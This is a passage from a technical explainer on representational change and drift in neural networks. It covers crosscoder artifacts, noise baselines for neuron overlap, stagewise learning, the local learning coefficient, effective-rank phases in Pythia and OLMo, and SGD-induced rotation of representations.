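A feature can have a large norm and do nothing for a particular task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore weighted features by their causal role when they applied crosscoders to checkpoints from pretraining, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also does. For a sentence with one correct and one wrong continuation, they defined m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct). A feature's indirect effect, IE, is m with the feature set to zero minus m with it left alone, so a positive value means that the feature supports the correct answer. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect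 is

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|).

With three checkpoints, the score for each is its share of the feature's total absolute effect. One feature that detects multi-word names scored 0.08, 0.15 and 0.77, so most of its effect on the grammar task came at the last checkpoint. Because the scores use absolute values, they don't show whether a feature helps or harms. In a comparison of two checkpoints, a feature that helps at one and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5, the same as a feature that helps equally at both. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, and they caution that this does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

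### When a shared feature looks unique

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the standard crosscoder loss can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, one of which they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, the sparsity weight λ is 1, and the ideal decoder norms are 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For the chat model, the best norm d minimises (2 − d)² + d, which gives d = 1.5. For the base model, it minimises (0.4 − d)² + d, which gives d = 0. The feature's relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, as if the base model didn't have the feature.

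The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept into a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature. A shared feature with a decoder norm of 1 in each model adds 2λf to the loss. Two features, one for each model, that always fire together add λf + λf, which is the same amount, so the loss does not prevent the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in identical directions.

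Latent Scaling tests whether a feature that a crosscoder marks as chat-only is in fact absent from the base model. It finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then divides this by the corresponding β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near 1 means that the feature is equally present in both models. The ratio reveals shrinkage when computed on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors, and decoupling when computed on its reconstructions. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder marked as chat-only failed the test.

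They replaced the penalty on decoder norms with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, so splitting a concept into two features uses two of those places instead of one. They then added supposedly chat-specific features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the half of the features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50 percent of the gap between the models' predictions, while the other half closed 6 percent. With the standard loss, ranking by norm did not identify the features that mattered for closing this gap.

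Minder and colleagues could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had begun to fire on different inputs. All checkpoints share the encoding f, so a feature cannot fire on one set of inputs early and another set later. This limitation is especially important for studying drift. In related work, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that when a method selects features jointly for several models, some of the measured agreement comes from the selection. When they let each model select its features alone, the ranking of two of the methods they compared reversed.

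### When a real difference goes missing

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces errors in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. Training therefore favors shared features when dictionary space is scarce. The remaining exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many mixed unrelated meanings. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared structure, and reducing their penalty to 10–20% of the usual level, made most of the exclusive features interpretable.

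Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved features for each model by forcing the other model's decoder weights for those features to zero. In simulated data where the exclusive concepts were known, this recovered more of them but usually produced more false positives. The standard loss tends to neglect fine-tuning that changes only rare activations, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a loss on the difference between the models' activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when activations differ substantially, so it may miss more of the change between checkpoints that are far apart.

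A feature can have similar decoder norms for every source and still depend on some sources more than others. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders across eight layers of a single model. The norms were spread almost evenly across the layers, but removing one layer's input at a time showed that a typical feature depended on only about two of them. The same test would work with checkpoints in place of layers.

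The number of exclusive features therefore means little without a comparison. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, combines a Latent Scaling check with a "null" crosscoder that provides a noise level. If the real crosscoder does not pass the comparison, *ChronoLens* marks conclusions about specific features as unsupported, but does not treat the failure as evidence that nothing changed.

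### How much change is only noise?

Overlap scores also need a noise level, because they depend on the choice of test inputs. For each construct, Wilam independently generated two sets of prompts from the same design. Each set had 720 prompts with the construct in its proper role and 720 with the same word elsewhere, such as the word "for" in a comment. Names, nesting and surrounding code varied at the rates found in a large collection of real Python. A neuron's score was its average response to the proper uses minus its average response to the others.

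At a single trained checkpoint, the carrier lists from the two prompt sets overlapped by only about 0.84, so about 16 percent of the carriers differed even though the network had not changed. If two checkpoints overlap by 0.70, the apparent turnover is 0.30, but only 0.14 exceeds this noise. Two random lists would overlap by 0.05, and the overlap in an untrained network was 0.28.

Wilam's noise unit for the full list of neuron scores is the distance √(2(1 − cos)) between the results from the two prompt sets. The median cosine between these results was 0.986, so the unit is about 0.17. Distances between checkpoints can be stated as multiples of this unit.

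The noise unit covers only some of the noise, because both prompt sets used the same eight basic code structures for each construct. Wilam therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling those structures. Changing the mix of prompt properties moved the scores by a median of 2.34 noise units, more than twice as much as drawing new prompts, so a change larger than one noise unit may still depend on the kind of prompts the researcher chose.

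### Mistakes that checkpoint spacing can cause

Wilam aimed to find when each construct's carriers stopped changing. The original rule counted a construct as settled once its overlap with a later checkpoint rose above 0.70 and stayed there. But overlap falls as the gap between checkpoints grows. Median overlap was 0.73 when the later checkpoint had seen 1.2 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the earlier one, and 0.61 when it had seen 1.65 to 2.1 times as many.

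Checkpoints near the end of a record can only be compared with ones that come soon after, so they show more overlap. Twelve constructs appeared to settle together at 1.527 trillion tokens, but one of them scored 0.61 or 0.72 at the same checkpoint, depending on which later checkpoint Wilam used. Comparing checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart gave 13 settling dates, again all at the last usable point, where the gap was shortest. The requirement to stay above the threshold could not rule out any of these dates because there were no later comparisons to check.

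In a separate branch of training, in which the learning rate fell, all 169 constructs appeared to have settled at the first checkpoint. The branch was so short that nearly every overlap was above the threshold from the start. None of the dates met the corrected rule, which requires an observed crossing from below the threshold, at least two later checkpoints, and agreement between the two ways of choosing comparison points.

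Wilam also miscalculated rates. An early draft divided the turnover between checkpoints by the number of steps separating them, which reached 91,000 late in training. That works only if turnover grows in proportion to the gap. At about 84 billion tokens, turnover beyond the noise was 0.19 over 1,000 steps but only 0.40 over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Dividing 0.40 by 25 gives 0.016 per 1,000 steps, about a twelfth of the measured 0.19. An attempted fix assumed zero turnover at zero gap, although two prompt sets give different results even at a single checkpoint. Subtracting the noise and comparing equal gaps changed the conclusion from "roughly constant" change to change that keeps slowing.

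The remaining mistake was measuring the size of a response in standardised units. Standardising an activation x as z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the neuron's average and spread on ordinary code, makes neurons comparable. But σ can shrink during training. If μ stays at 0 and x falls from 1.0 to 0.8 while σ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, z rises from 2 to 3.2. In Wilam's data, the standardised size rose for 144 of the 169 constructs, while the raw size fell for 148. Standardised responses are useful for choosing carriers at one checkpoint, but raw responses are safer for measuring growth or decline.

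| Question | Instrument | Result for a pure rotation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do an input's activations point the same way? | Cosine similarity | Falls, to 0 for the 90-degree turn | Mistaking a new code for lost information |
| Do the same neurons respond most? | Overlap of top neurons | Usually falls | Ignoring prompt noise and checkpoint gaps |
| Is the geometry similar? | CKA | 1 | Missing the loss of a low-variance direction |
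| Are the representations linearly related? | CCA | 1 | Perfect correlations when there are too few inputs |
| What change remains after the best rotation? | Procrustes alignment | 0 | Overfitting the rotation |
| Is the information still available? | Refitted probe | Same accuracy | A ceiling that hides change |
| Does an old readout still work? | Frozen probe | Usually gets worse | Mistaking a new code for lost information |
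| Does the network rely on these neurons? | Ablation | Effects move between neurons | Redundant neurons that hide each other's importance |
| Which features appear, persist or vanish? | Crosscoder with relative decoder norm | Same features, new directions | Exclusive features that the loss creates or hides |
| When does a feature matter for a task? | Relative indirect effect | 0.5 for two checkpoints | Treating help and harm as the same |

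## What changes while a network is still learning?

While the loss is falling, much of the change in a network's representations is directed, because gradient descent moves them towards activations that give better predictions. By the strict definition this is learning rather than drift, although measures such as cosine similarity can fall in both cases. Learning doesn't always make a network more complicated. In several experiments, networks became simpler for a while as their predictions improved.

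### One pattern at a time

Even a deep linear network, which has a hidden layer but no rule that sets negative sums to zero, learns in stages. Its output is ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. Multiplying the two matrices gives a single matrix that computes the same function, so the hidden layer adds no expressive capacity. But Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that it does change the course of training.

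Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, divided the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes. Each mode links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and its strength, s, measures how strongly the two go together in the data. Their example has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and properties such as moving, flying and having petals. A strong mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

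Let a be the weight from a mode's inputs to the hidden layer, and b the weight from the hidden layer to its outputs. The network has fully learned the mode when ab = s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the modes don't interfere with one another, and the learning rate is small, gradient descent follows

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, so when both are near zero, neither grows much. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), which has the solution

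u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. The product grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong patterns first.

For example, suppose two modes have strengths of 4 and 1, both products start at 0.001, and τ is 1. The squared error in the last column is the sum of (s − u)² for the two modes.

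| Time | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 6.24 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

At time 2, the network has learned the strong mode and almost nothing of the weak one, so the matrix W₂W₁ is close to rank 1. By time 5, its rank is clearly 2. With more modes, the rank keeps growing in steps, and the loss falls sharply at each step. A network with no hidden layer would not learn in stages. Each of its modes approaches full strength as 1 − e^(−t/τ), so both would be about 63 percent complete at time 1. The two networks can represent the same functions and differ only in the path gradient descent takes.

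The hidden representation develops in the same order, because an item's activation along a mode is proportional to √u. If the strong mode separated animals from plants and the weak one separated the canary from the salmon, at time 2 the animals would already be far from the plants, while the canary and salmon would still be close together. The solution determines the activations only up to a rotation, so two networks that start from different random weights can develop the same geometry with different responses in their individual units.

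These equations assume small starting weights. Simulations of linear networks with small random weights matched them closely. A nonlinear network on the same task behaved similarly, although Saxe and colleagues thought the similarity probably depended on the task. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians had proved stepwise growth for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but not for the whole of training in deeper ones.

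The order of learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a theorem about spectral gradient descent, a simplified model of the Muon optimiser. Under this rule, all modes grow at the same speed from the start, and the time each takes to finish is proportional to √s. The weak mode in the example would therefore finish first, in half the time the strong one needs.

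### Simple statistics first

Nonlinear networks also tend to start with simple patterns. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2019 finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a linear classifier can largely explain a network's predictions early in training, even when the network is highly nonlinear. The network learns more complex functions later. In the earlier example with one input, this would be like fitting the straight line before the bent graph.

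Refinetti and colleagues (2022, published 2023) described the order in which networks learn in terms of statistics. As *Position* (2026) summarises it, networks first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later relationships among three or more values. With photographs, a network might first use the average colour difference between pictures of ships, which are bluer, and pictures of deer. Belrose and colleagues confirmed the trend on real data in 2024. Language models progress similarly, learning first how common each token is, then which token tends to follow which (bigrams), then sequences of three.

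This order may be due to frequency rather than simplicity. *Position* suggests that networks might just learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data often happen to be simple. The linear network can't distinguish between these explanations, because its strong modes are by definition those that account for a lot of the data.

### Five stages in a small language model

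A transformer has no single matrix whose rank could show its progress. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the local learning coefficient, which is roughly a count of how many parameters matter near the network's current setting. Around a minimum of the loss, consider all the parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks approximately in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The exact formula can include a logarithmic factor.)

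With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second parameter has no effect, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ = 1/2. Each parameter with an ordinary quadratic effect contributes 1/2, a parameter with no effect contributes nothing, and one that appears as w⁴ contributes 1/4. A loss of 100w² gives the same λ as w², so λ doesn't measure how steep the loss is. λ differs between the first two losses even though the architecture has two parameters in both cases, so it measures effective complexity, not expressive capacity.

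For a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient λ by adding noise to the parameters near a checkpoint and measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise means many changes are harmless, so λ is low. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, which a network midway through training hasn't reached, but Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training.

Their language model had about 3 million parameters in two attention layers, with no feed-forward layers. They plotted the coefficient over training, placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in each stage.

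| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which. |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three and four. |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form. |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier parts of a text. |
| 5 | From 17,000 | They found no significant change. |

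Each attention layer consists of several heads. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". The induction head relies on a previous-token head, which gives each position information about the token before it.

The heads that later formed this circuit began to use shared directions in the residual stream during stage 2, before the circuit had a measurable effect on the model's outputs or attention patterns. During stage 3, the local learning coefficient fell, which suggests that the model became simpler while part of the circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues didn't identify the cause of this fall, but they suspected an interaction between heads.

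Runs with other random starts went through similar stages. Finding nothing in stage 5 is weak evidence that the representations had stopped changing, because only large changes are likely to show up in the coefficient. The coefficient doesn't change at all if the activations and readout rotate together.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Effective rank measures the representations more directly. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculated it as

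effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ,

where σᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal direction, so pᵢ is that direction's share of the total. Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has all the variance, the effective rank is 1.

In the two-mode network above, the hidden layer's variance along each mode equals u, so the layer's effective rank is 2 at the start, 1.03 at time 1 and 1.63 at time 5. The starting value is high because effective rank ignores overall scale, so two tiny equal variances count as much as two large ones. A fall in effective rank early in training may only mean that one useful direction has outgrown the initial noise.

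Li and colleagues measured the last layer's activations for the final token of each text. They studied two model families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Pythia, at 160 million to 12 billion. The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank of the activations went through three phases.

In the first phase, the representations collapsed rapidly while the learning rate was still ramping up, and the models' outputs were repetitive and depended little on context. In the second phase, expansion, effective rank grew by a factor of two to three, and the models' predictions came to match the statistics of short sequences in the training data more closely. The third phase was compression, in which variance became concentrated along the leading directions and effective rank fell. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model later showed signs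 of further expansion and compression, so there may be more than three phases.

Li and colleagues measured how closely a model followed short sequences by comparing its probabilities with those of a simple predictor that looks up the longest matching context in the training data. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, almost 90 percent of the matching contexts were at most five tokens long. Agreement with the predictor peaked late in the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose during both expansion and compression. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement came during compression, when the models appeared to make more use of longer contexts.

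Li and colleagues interpret these changes in geometry as changes in "expressive capacity". But each model kept the same architecture, so their results are better understood as changes in effective complexity. Effective rank is only indirect evidence of that complexity, because it describes the spread of activations rather than the function the network computes.

After compression, the low-variance directions can still hold most of the information a task needs. When Li and colleagues kept only the top 10 directions in Pythia-1B, its SciQ accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.225. When they removed only those 10 directions, accuracy was 0.849.

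The same phases appeared in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which penalises low probabilities for the correct token. The model first separated the common tokens, then spread out its representations as its predictions for those tokens became more confident. Later it separated the rare tokens, mostly by reusing the dominant directions, which lowered the effective rank.

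In the small model, compression occurred only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. It disappeared when Li and colleagues removed either condition or used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Real language models meet both conditions. The two-mode network uses squared error, and after an initial fall its effective rank only rises, towards about 1.65. Li and colleagues' controls support the explanation for the small model, but in the large models the link between the phases and task performance is only a correlation.

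### Features that emerge, persist and vanish

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) followed individual features by training crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. It studied a middle layer in models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

Some features were present in the random starting network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned almost at right angles to their old directions. After that they turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after this large turn.

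Most of the features that emerged during training were present in more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of the checkpoints came from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to be present in almost all of those 21 to pass 60 percent. However, crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so they may make features look more persistent than they are.

Simpler features tended to appear earlier, though there were many exceptions. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the correlation between a feature's rating and the time it peaked was only 0.31.

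Ge and colleagues also measured how much room each feature has in activation space. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two equally strong features that point the same way have 1/2 each. The total across all features first fell, then rose around the turning point, to about 70 percent of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret this as the old features being squeezed together to make room for new ones. Before the turning point, the models had mostly learned how common single tokens and pairs of tokens were, and their loss was close to the lowest achievable from those statistics alone.

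Bayazit and colleagues compared fewer checkpoints but tested which features affected grammar. Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 percent to more than 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The turning point that Ge and colleagues found at step 1,000 falls within this period, since each step uses roughly 2 million tokens.

Accuracy then stayed about the same until 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. Detectors for particular word fragments, such as "-ans", lost influence, while features for broader classes, such as prepositions and nouns formed from verbs, gained it. The influence of one feature that often detects the word "man" almost vanished and then returned, with 52 percent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and 46 percent at 286 billion. Few features followed this pattern, and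 most of those were hard to interpret.

The gap was longer in OLMo-1B, whose accuracy on the grammar tests mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens while its middle-layer activations kept changing up to 3 trillion, about 90 times as much data. This could be drift relative to the grammar tests, but the model was being trained to predict all kinds of text. It may have been improving at other things, and that may have caused some of the change in its grammar representations.

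### The readout has to learn too

A model can encode information before its outputs reflect it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the matrix that turns a language model's last hidden state into a score for each token. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. None of the readouts they tried from later intermediate checkpoints did better on the step-512 hidden states.

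In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, which includes the turning point at step 1,000. To test whether the readout's learning speed affected the delay, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters and changed only the readout's learning rate. With a faster readout, the gap between what the probe could decode and what the model expressed closed sooner, and the final losses were almost the same. A sudden improvement in the outputs early in training may therefore come from the readout learning to use a representation that was already there.

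Probes also miss part of what happens during learning. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the loss gradient lies along the directions a probe uses for a concept, such as part of speech. They compared this share with the share expected for random directions, then subtracted the result for probes trained on random labels. A positive score means the loss is especially sensitive to the directions that encode the concept.

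For 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B, the score for how sensitive the loss is to a concept had its first clear peak before the concept's probe improved fastest. But the loss sometimes became sensitive to the same concept again much later. In one layer of Pythia-1B, the score for word frequency peaked early, fell, and ended high, while the score for part of speech peaked once and stayed lower afterwards. A probe whose performance has levelled off can't show whether the loss is still sensitive to the directions it uses.

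### Does complexity rise steadily?

Networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, but the network as a whole does not become steadily more complex. The fall in the local learning coefficient during stage 3 of the small language model is one counterexample. A clearer one comes from another model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its coefficient fell substantially while its performance on typical inputs kept improving. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales activations, dropped to zero, so its predictions depended on only a few directions. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall. The model also got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

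The theory of linear networks predicts only increases in rank, so it can't explain the falls in λ. A formula from Bayesian statistics allows for them. It gives a region of parameter space a score of approximately nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss, and lower scores are better. The score improves if λ falls while the loss stays the same, or if λ rises but the loss falls enough to compensate. But the formula describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, and Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of the falls an open problem.

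Whether complexity rises also depends on the measure. In the two-mode network, the effective rank of the hidden layer falls from 2 to 1.03 while the network learns its first real pattern. In Pythia, the total dimensionality of features rose after the turning point, while effective rank rose and then fell. The two Pythia results are compatible because total dimensionality measures how much features overlap in a middle layer, while effective rank measures how variance is spread in the last layer.

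Feature counts can also be ambiguous. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that some early features worked in only one language, such as one that detected main verbs in English. Later in training, many of these merged into features that worked across several languages. The merged features are more abstract, but fewer of them are needed to perform the same functions.

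## Why do representations keep moving after performance has levelled off?

A network can perform a task equally well with many different parameter settings, and noise in training keeps pushing it from one to another. One account is that the network wanders at random among these settings. The other is that noise pushes it slowly towards settings of a particular kind, such as ones with fewer active units.

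### Many solutions with the same loss

A solution manifold is a connected set of parameter settings that all give the same minimal expected loss (the average loss over the data distribution). Two-layer linear networks, which compute ŷ = WUx with hidden representation h = Ux, have large solution manifolds. Replacing U with QU and W with WQ⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because WQ⁻¹QU = WU.

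In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution for these networks and found that the hidden representations can be almost arbitrary. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the items of a small hierarchy in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right outputs. Much of this freedom disappears if the weights also have to be as small as possible. The remaining solutions differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all have the same geometry.

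Braun and colleagues also simulated random walks along solution manifolds. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs had not changed. Because they imposed the walks, these simulations show only that drift is possible, not that gradient descent causes it.

### How sampling noise becomes a rotation

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derived the random walk from training itself. Their linear network has n inputs and at least as many hidden units, and it learns to reproduce its input. Each training step uses one new example, drawn by i.i.d. sampling. The loss on an example x is

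½‖x − WUx‖² + (γ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²).

The second part is weight decay, and γ is its strength.

Suppose the n inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The solutions then satisfy WWᵀ = (1 − γ)I and U = Wᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The output is (1 − γ)x, slightly smaller than the input because of weight decay. With two inputs, two hidden units and γ = 0.1, the representations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have length √0.9, or about 0.95. The pair can point in any direction, so the solutions form a circle, with one point for each angle. (Mirror-image solutions form a separate circle.)

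On the manifold the average gradient is zero, but the gradient for a single example usually isn't. Each example leaves an error of γx, which pushes the weights to grow, while weight decay pushes them to shrink. An unusually large input makes the weights grow overall, and a small one lets them shrink. If γ were zero, the network would reproduce every input exactly, every gradient would be zero, and the weights would stop moving.

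These pushes move the network slightly off the manifold by changing the lengths of the representations or the angles between them. The average gradient then pulls it back, so the deviations stay small, with a variance of ηγ² in each direction the noise affects, where η is the learning rate.

No example pushes the network along the manifold when the network is exactly on it, but examples do push it slightly along when it is a little off. Suppose the representation of (1, 0) has become a little too long. An example in which both inputs are positive then turns the pair of representations slightly one way, and an example in which the inputs have opposite signs turns it the other way. Both kinds of example are equally common, so the turns average to zero. But every angle gives the same loss, so nothing brings the network back to its old angle, and the turns accumulate as a random walk.

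### How fast the rotation is

For the representations of two inputs at right angles, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that the diffusion rate is

D = (1/16) η³γ⁴(n + 2) / (1 − γ).

Here D is half the mean squared angle, in radians, by which one representation turns towards the other in a single training step. As before, η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of weight decay, and n is the number of inputs.

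With η = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and n = 3, D = (1/16) × 0.001 × 0.0001 × 5 / 0.9, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per step. Each representation can turn towards either of two others, so its total rate is twice that, about 6.9 × 10⁻⁸. The mean squared angle after T steps is 2 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ × T. After a million steps it is 0.139, which gives a root-mean-square angle of 0.37 radians, or about 21 degrees. A typical turn in one step is about 0.02 degrees. If a million of these turns all went in the same direction, the representation would complete about 59 full rotations.

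The diffusion rate depends on the cube of the learning rate, η, because η enters at both stages of the process. The turn in one step is proportional to η times the size of the deviation from the manifold, √η·γ, times another factor of γ from the gradient, which gives η^(3/2)γ². The diffusion rate scales with the square of this turn, η³γ⁴. Halving the learning rate therefore divides the diffusion rate by eight, and the rotation after a million steps falls from 21 degrees to about 7.5.

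Pashakhanloo and Koulakov checked the theory by training more than 10,000 copies of a network from the same starting point, each with different random examples. The measured rates closely matched the predictions. Some of these simulations used η = 0.005, γ = 0.04 and n = 10. For Gaussian inputs at those settings, the formula gives a rotation of only about 0.12 degrees in a million steps, so drift of this kind can be negligible. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, so the figure of 21 degrees is a rough estimate.

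The theory also predicts that frequent inputs drift less than rare ones. Suppose one input appears with probability α, and the rest are random as before. When α is one half and n is large, the frequent input's representation drifts at about 46 percent of the rate of the others. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov attribute this to the gradient, which tends to preserve the representations of frequent inputs. Schoonover and colleagues had found in 2021 that responses to familiar smells drifted more slowly in the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells.

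This prediction only compares inputs within one network. Under the same formulas, raising α from zero to one half makes every representation drift faster per training step, and the frequent input's rate rises about 3.7 times. In a language model, Wilam found no sign that more frequent constructs changed their carriers more slowly.

### Inputs that the task ignores

In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) extended the theory to four networks that learn to ignore part of their input. Two used Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The other two, an autoencoder and a two-layer network that learned a given linear mapping, used stochastic gradient descent. The autoencoder reproduces its input through a hidden layer too small to hold all of it.

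The simplest of the four uses Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule that learns to represent the m directions in which the input varies most. Each example x is the sum of a part the network represents, x_r, and a part it does not represent, x_i. Once the network has learned the task, one example changes its weights by ηWx_r x_iᵀ. This change is zero unless both parts happen to occur in the same example. Later examples correct the error this coincidence causes but leave a small rotation behind, as in the earlier derivation.

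If the relevant directions have variance 1 and the ignored ones have a much smaller variance λ, the total drift rate of a representation under Oja's rule is approximately

(η³λ²/8)(m − 1)(n − m),

where n − m is the number of ignored directions. Doubling their variance quadruples the rate, and doubling their number doubles it. The autoencoder's formula has the same form, with 32 in place of 8 and the number of hidden units in place of m.

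In the network that learned a given mapping, weight decay causes drift even without the ignored inputs, which add to it. If k of the n input directions are relevant and each ignored direction has variance λ, the drift rate is proportional to (k − 1)(k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2). With three relevant directions and ten ignored ones of variance 0.1, the second factor rises from 5 to 5.5, so the ignored inputs increase drift by only 10 percent.

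Pashakhanloo also tested three of the networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after reducing each image to 20 numbers. As the networks represented more of the 20 dimensions, drift rose and then fell, reaching zero when they represented all of them. With more dimensions, the representations can rotate in more ways, but there are fewer ignored dimensions to supply the noise. The formulas apply only to linear networks, but in simulations of a nonlinear network that tracked a position on a ring, stronger irrelevant inputs also made the representations change faster.

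The diffusion rate is proportional to the square of the learning rate, rather than its cube, if single examples can push a network along the manifold even when the network has not deviated from it. Random noise added directly to the weights, as in models of unreliable synapses, also pushes the network along the manifold without first pushing it off. In the MNIST simulations, when this noise was strong, drift kept rising with the number of represented dimensions instead of rising and then falling.

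### When noise has a preferred direction

In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, rotating the representations changes neither the loss nor how steeply it rises nearby. Every solution is equally flat, so noise doesn't push the network towards any particular one. On other manifolds, some solutions are flatter than others, and noise can move a network steadily towards the flatter ones.

Ratzon and colleagues illustrated this with the loss L = (xy)², where x and y are two parameters. The loss is zero whenever y = 0, so every point on the x-axis is a solution. The gradient is (2xy², 2x²y). Suppose x = 2 and noise pushes y up to 0.1. The gradient is then (0.04, 0.8), and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 brings y back to 0.02 and moves x to 1.996. If noise pushes y down to −0.1 instead, the step brings y to −0.02 and x still moves to 1.996. Both pushes move x the same way because its gradient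 depends on y². The curvature in the y direction is 2x², so the valley around the x-axis gets flatter as x shrinks.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a similar result for networks trained with label noise, which adds a new random error to the correct answer at every step. Once the network fits its training data, it settles only at points on the zero-error manifold that minimise, at least locally,

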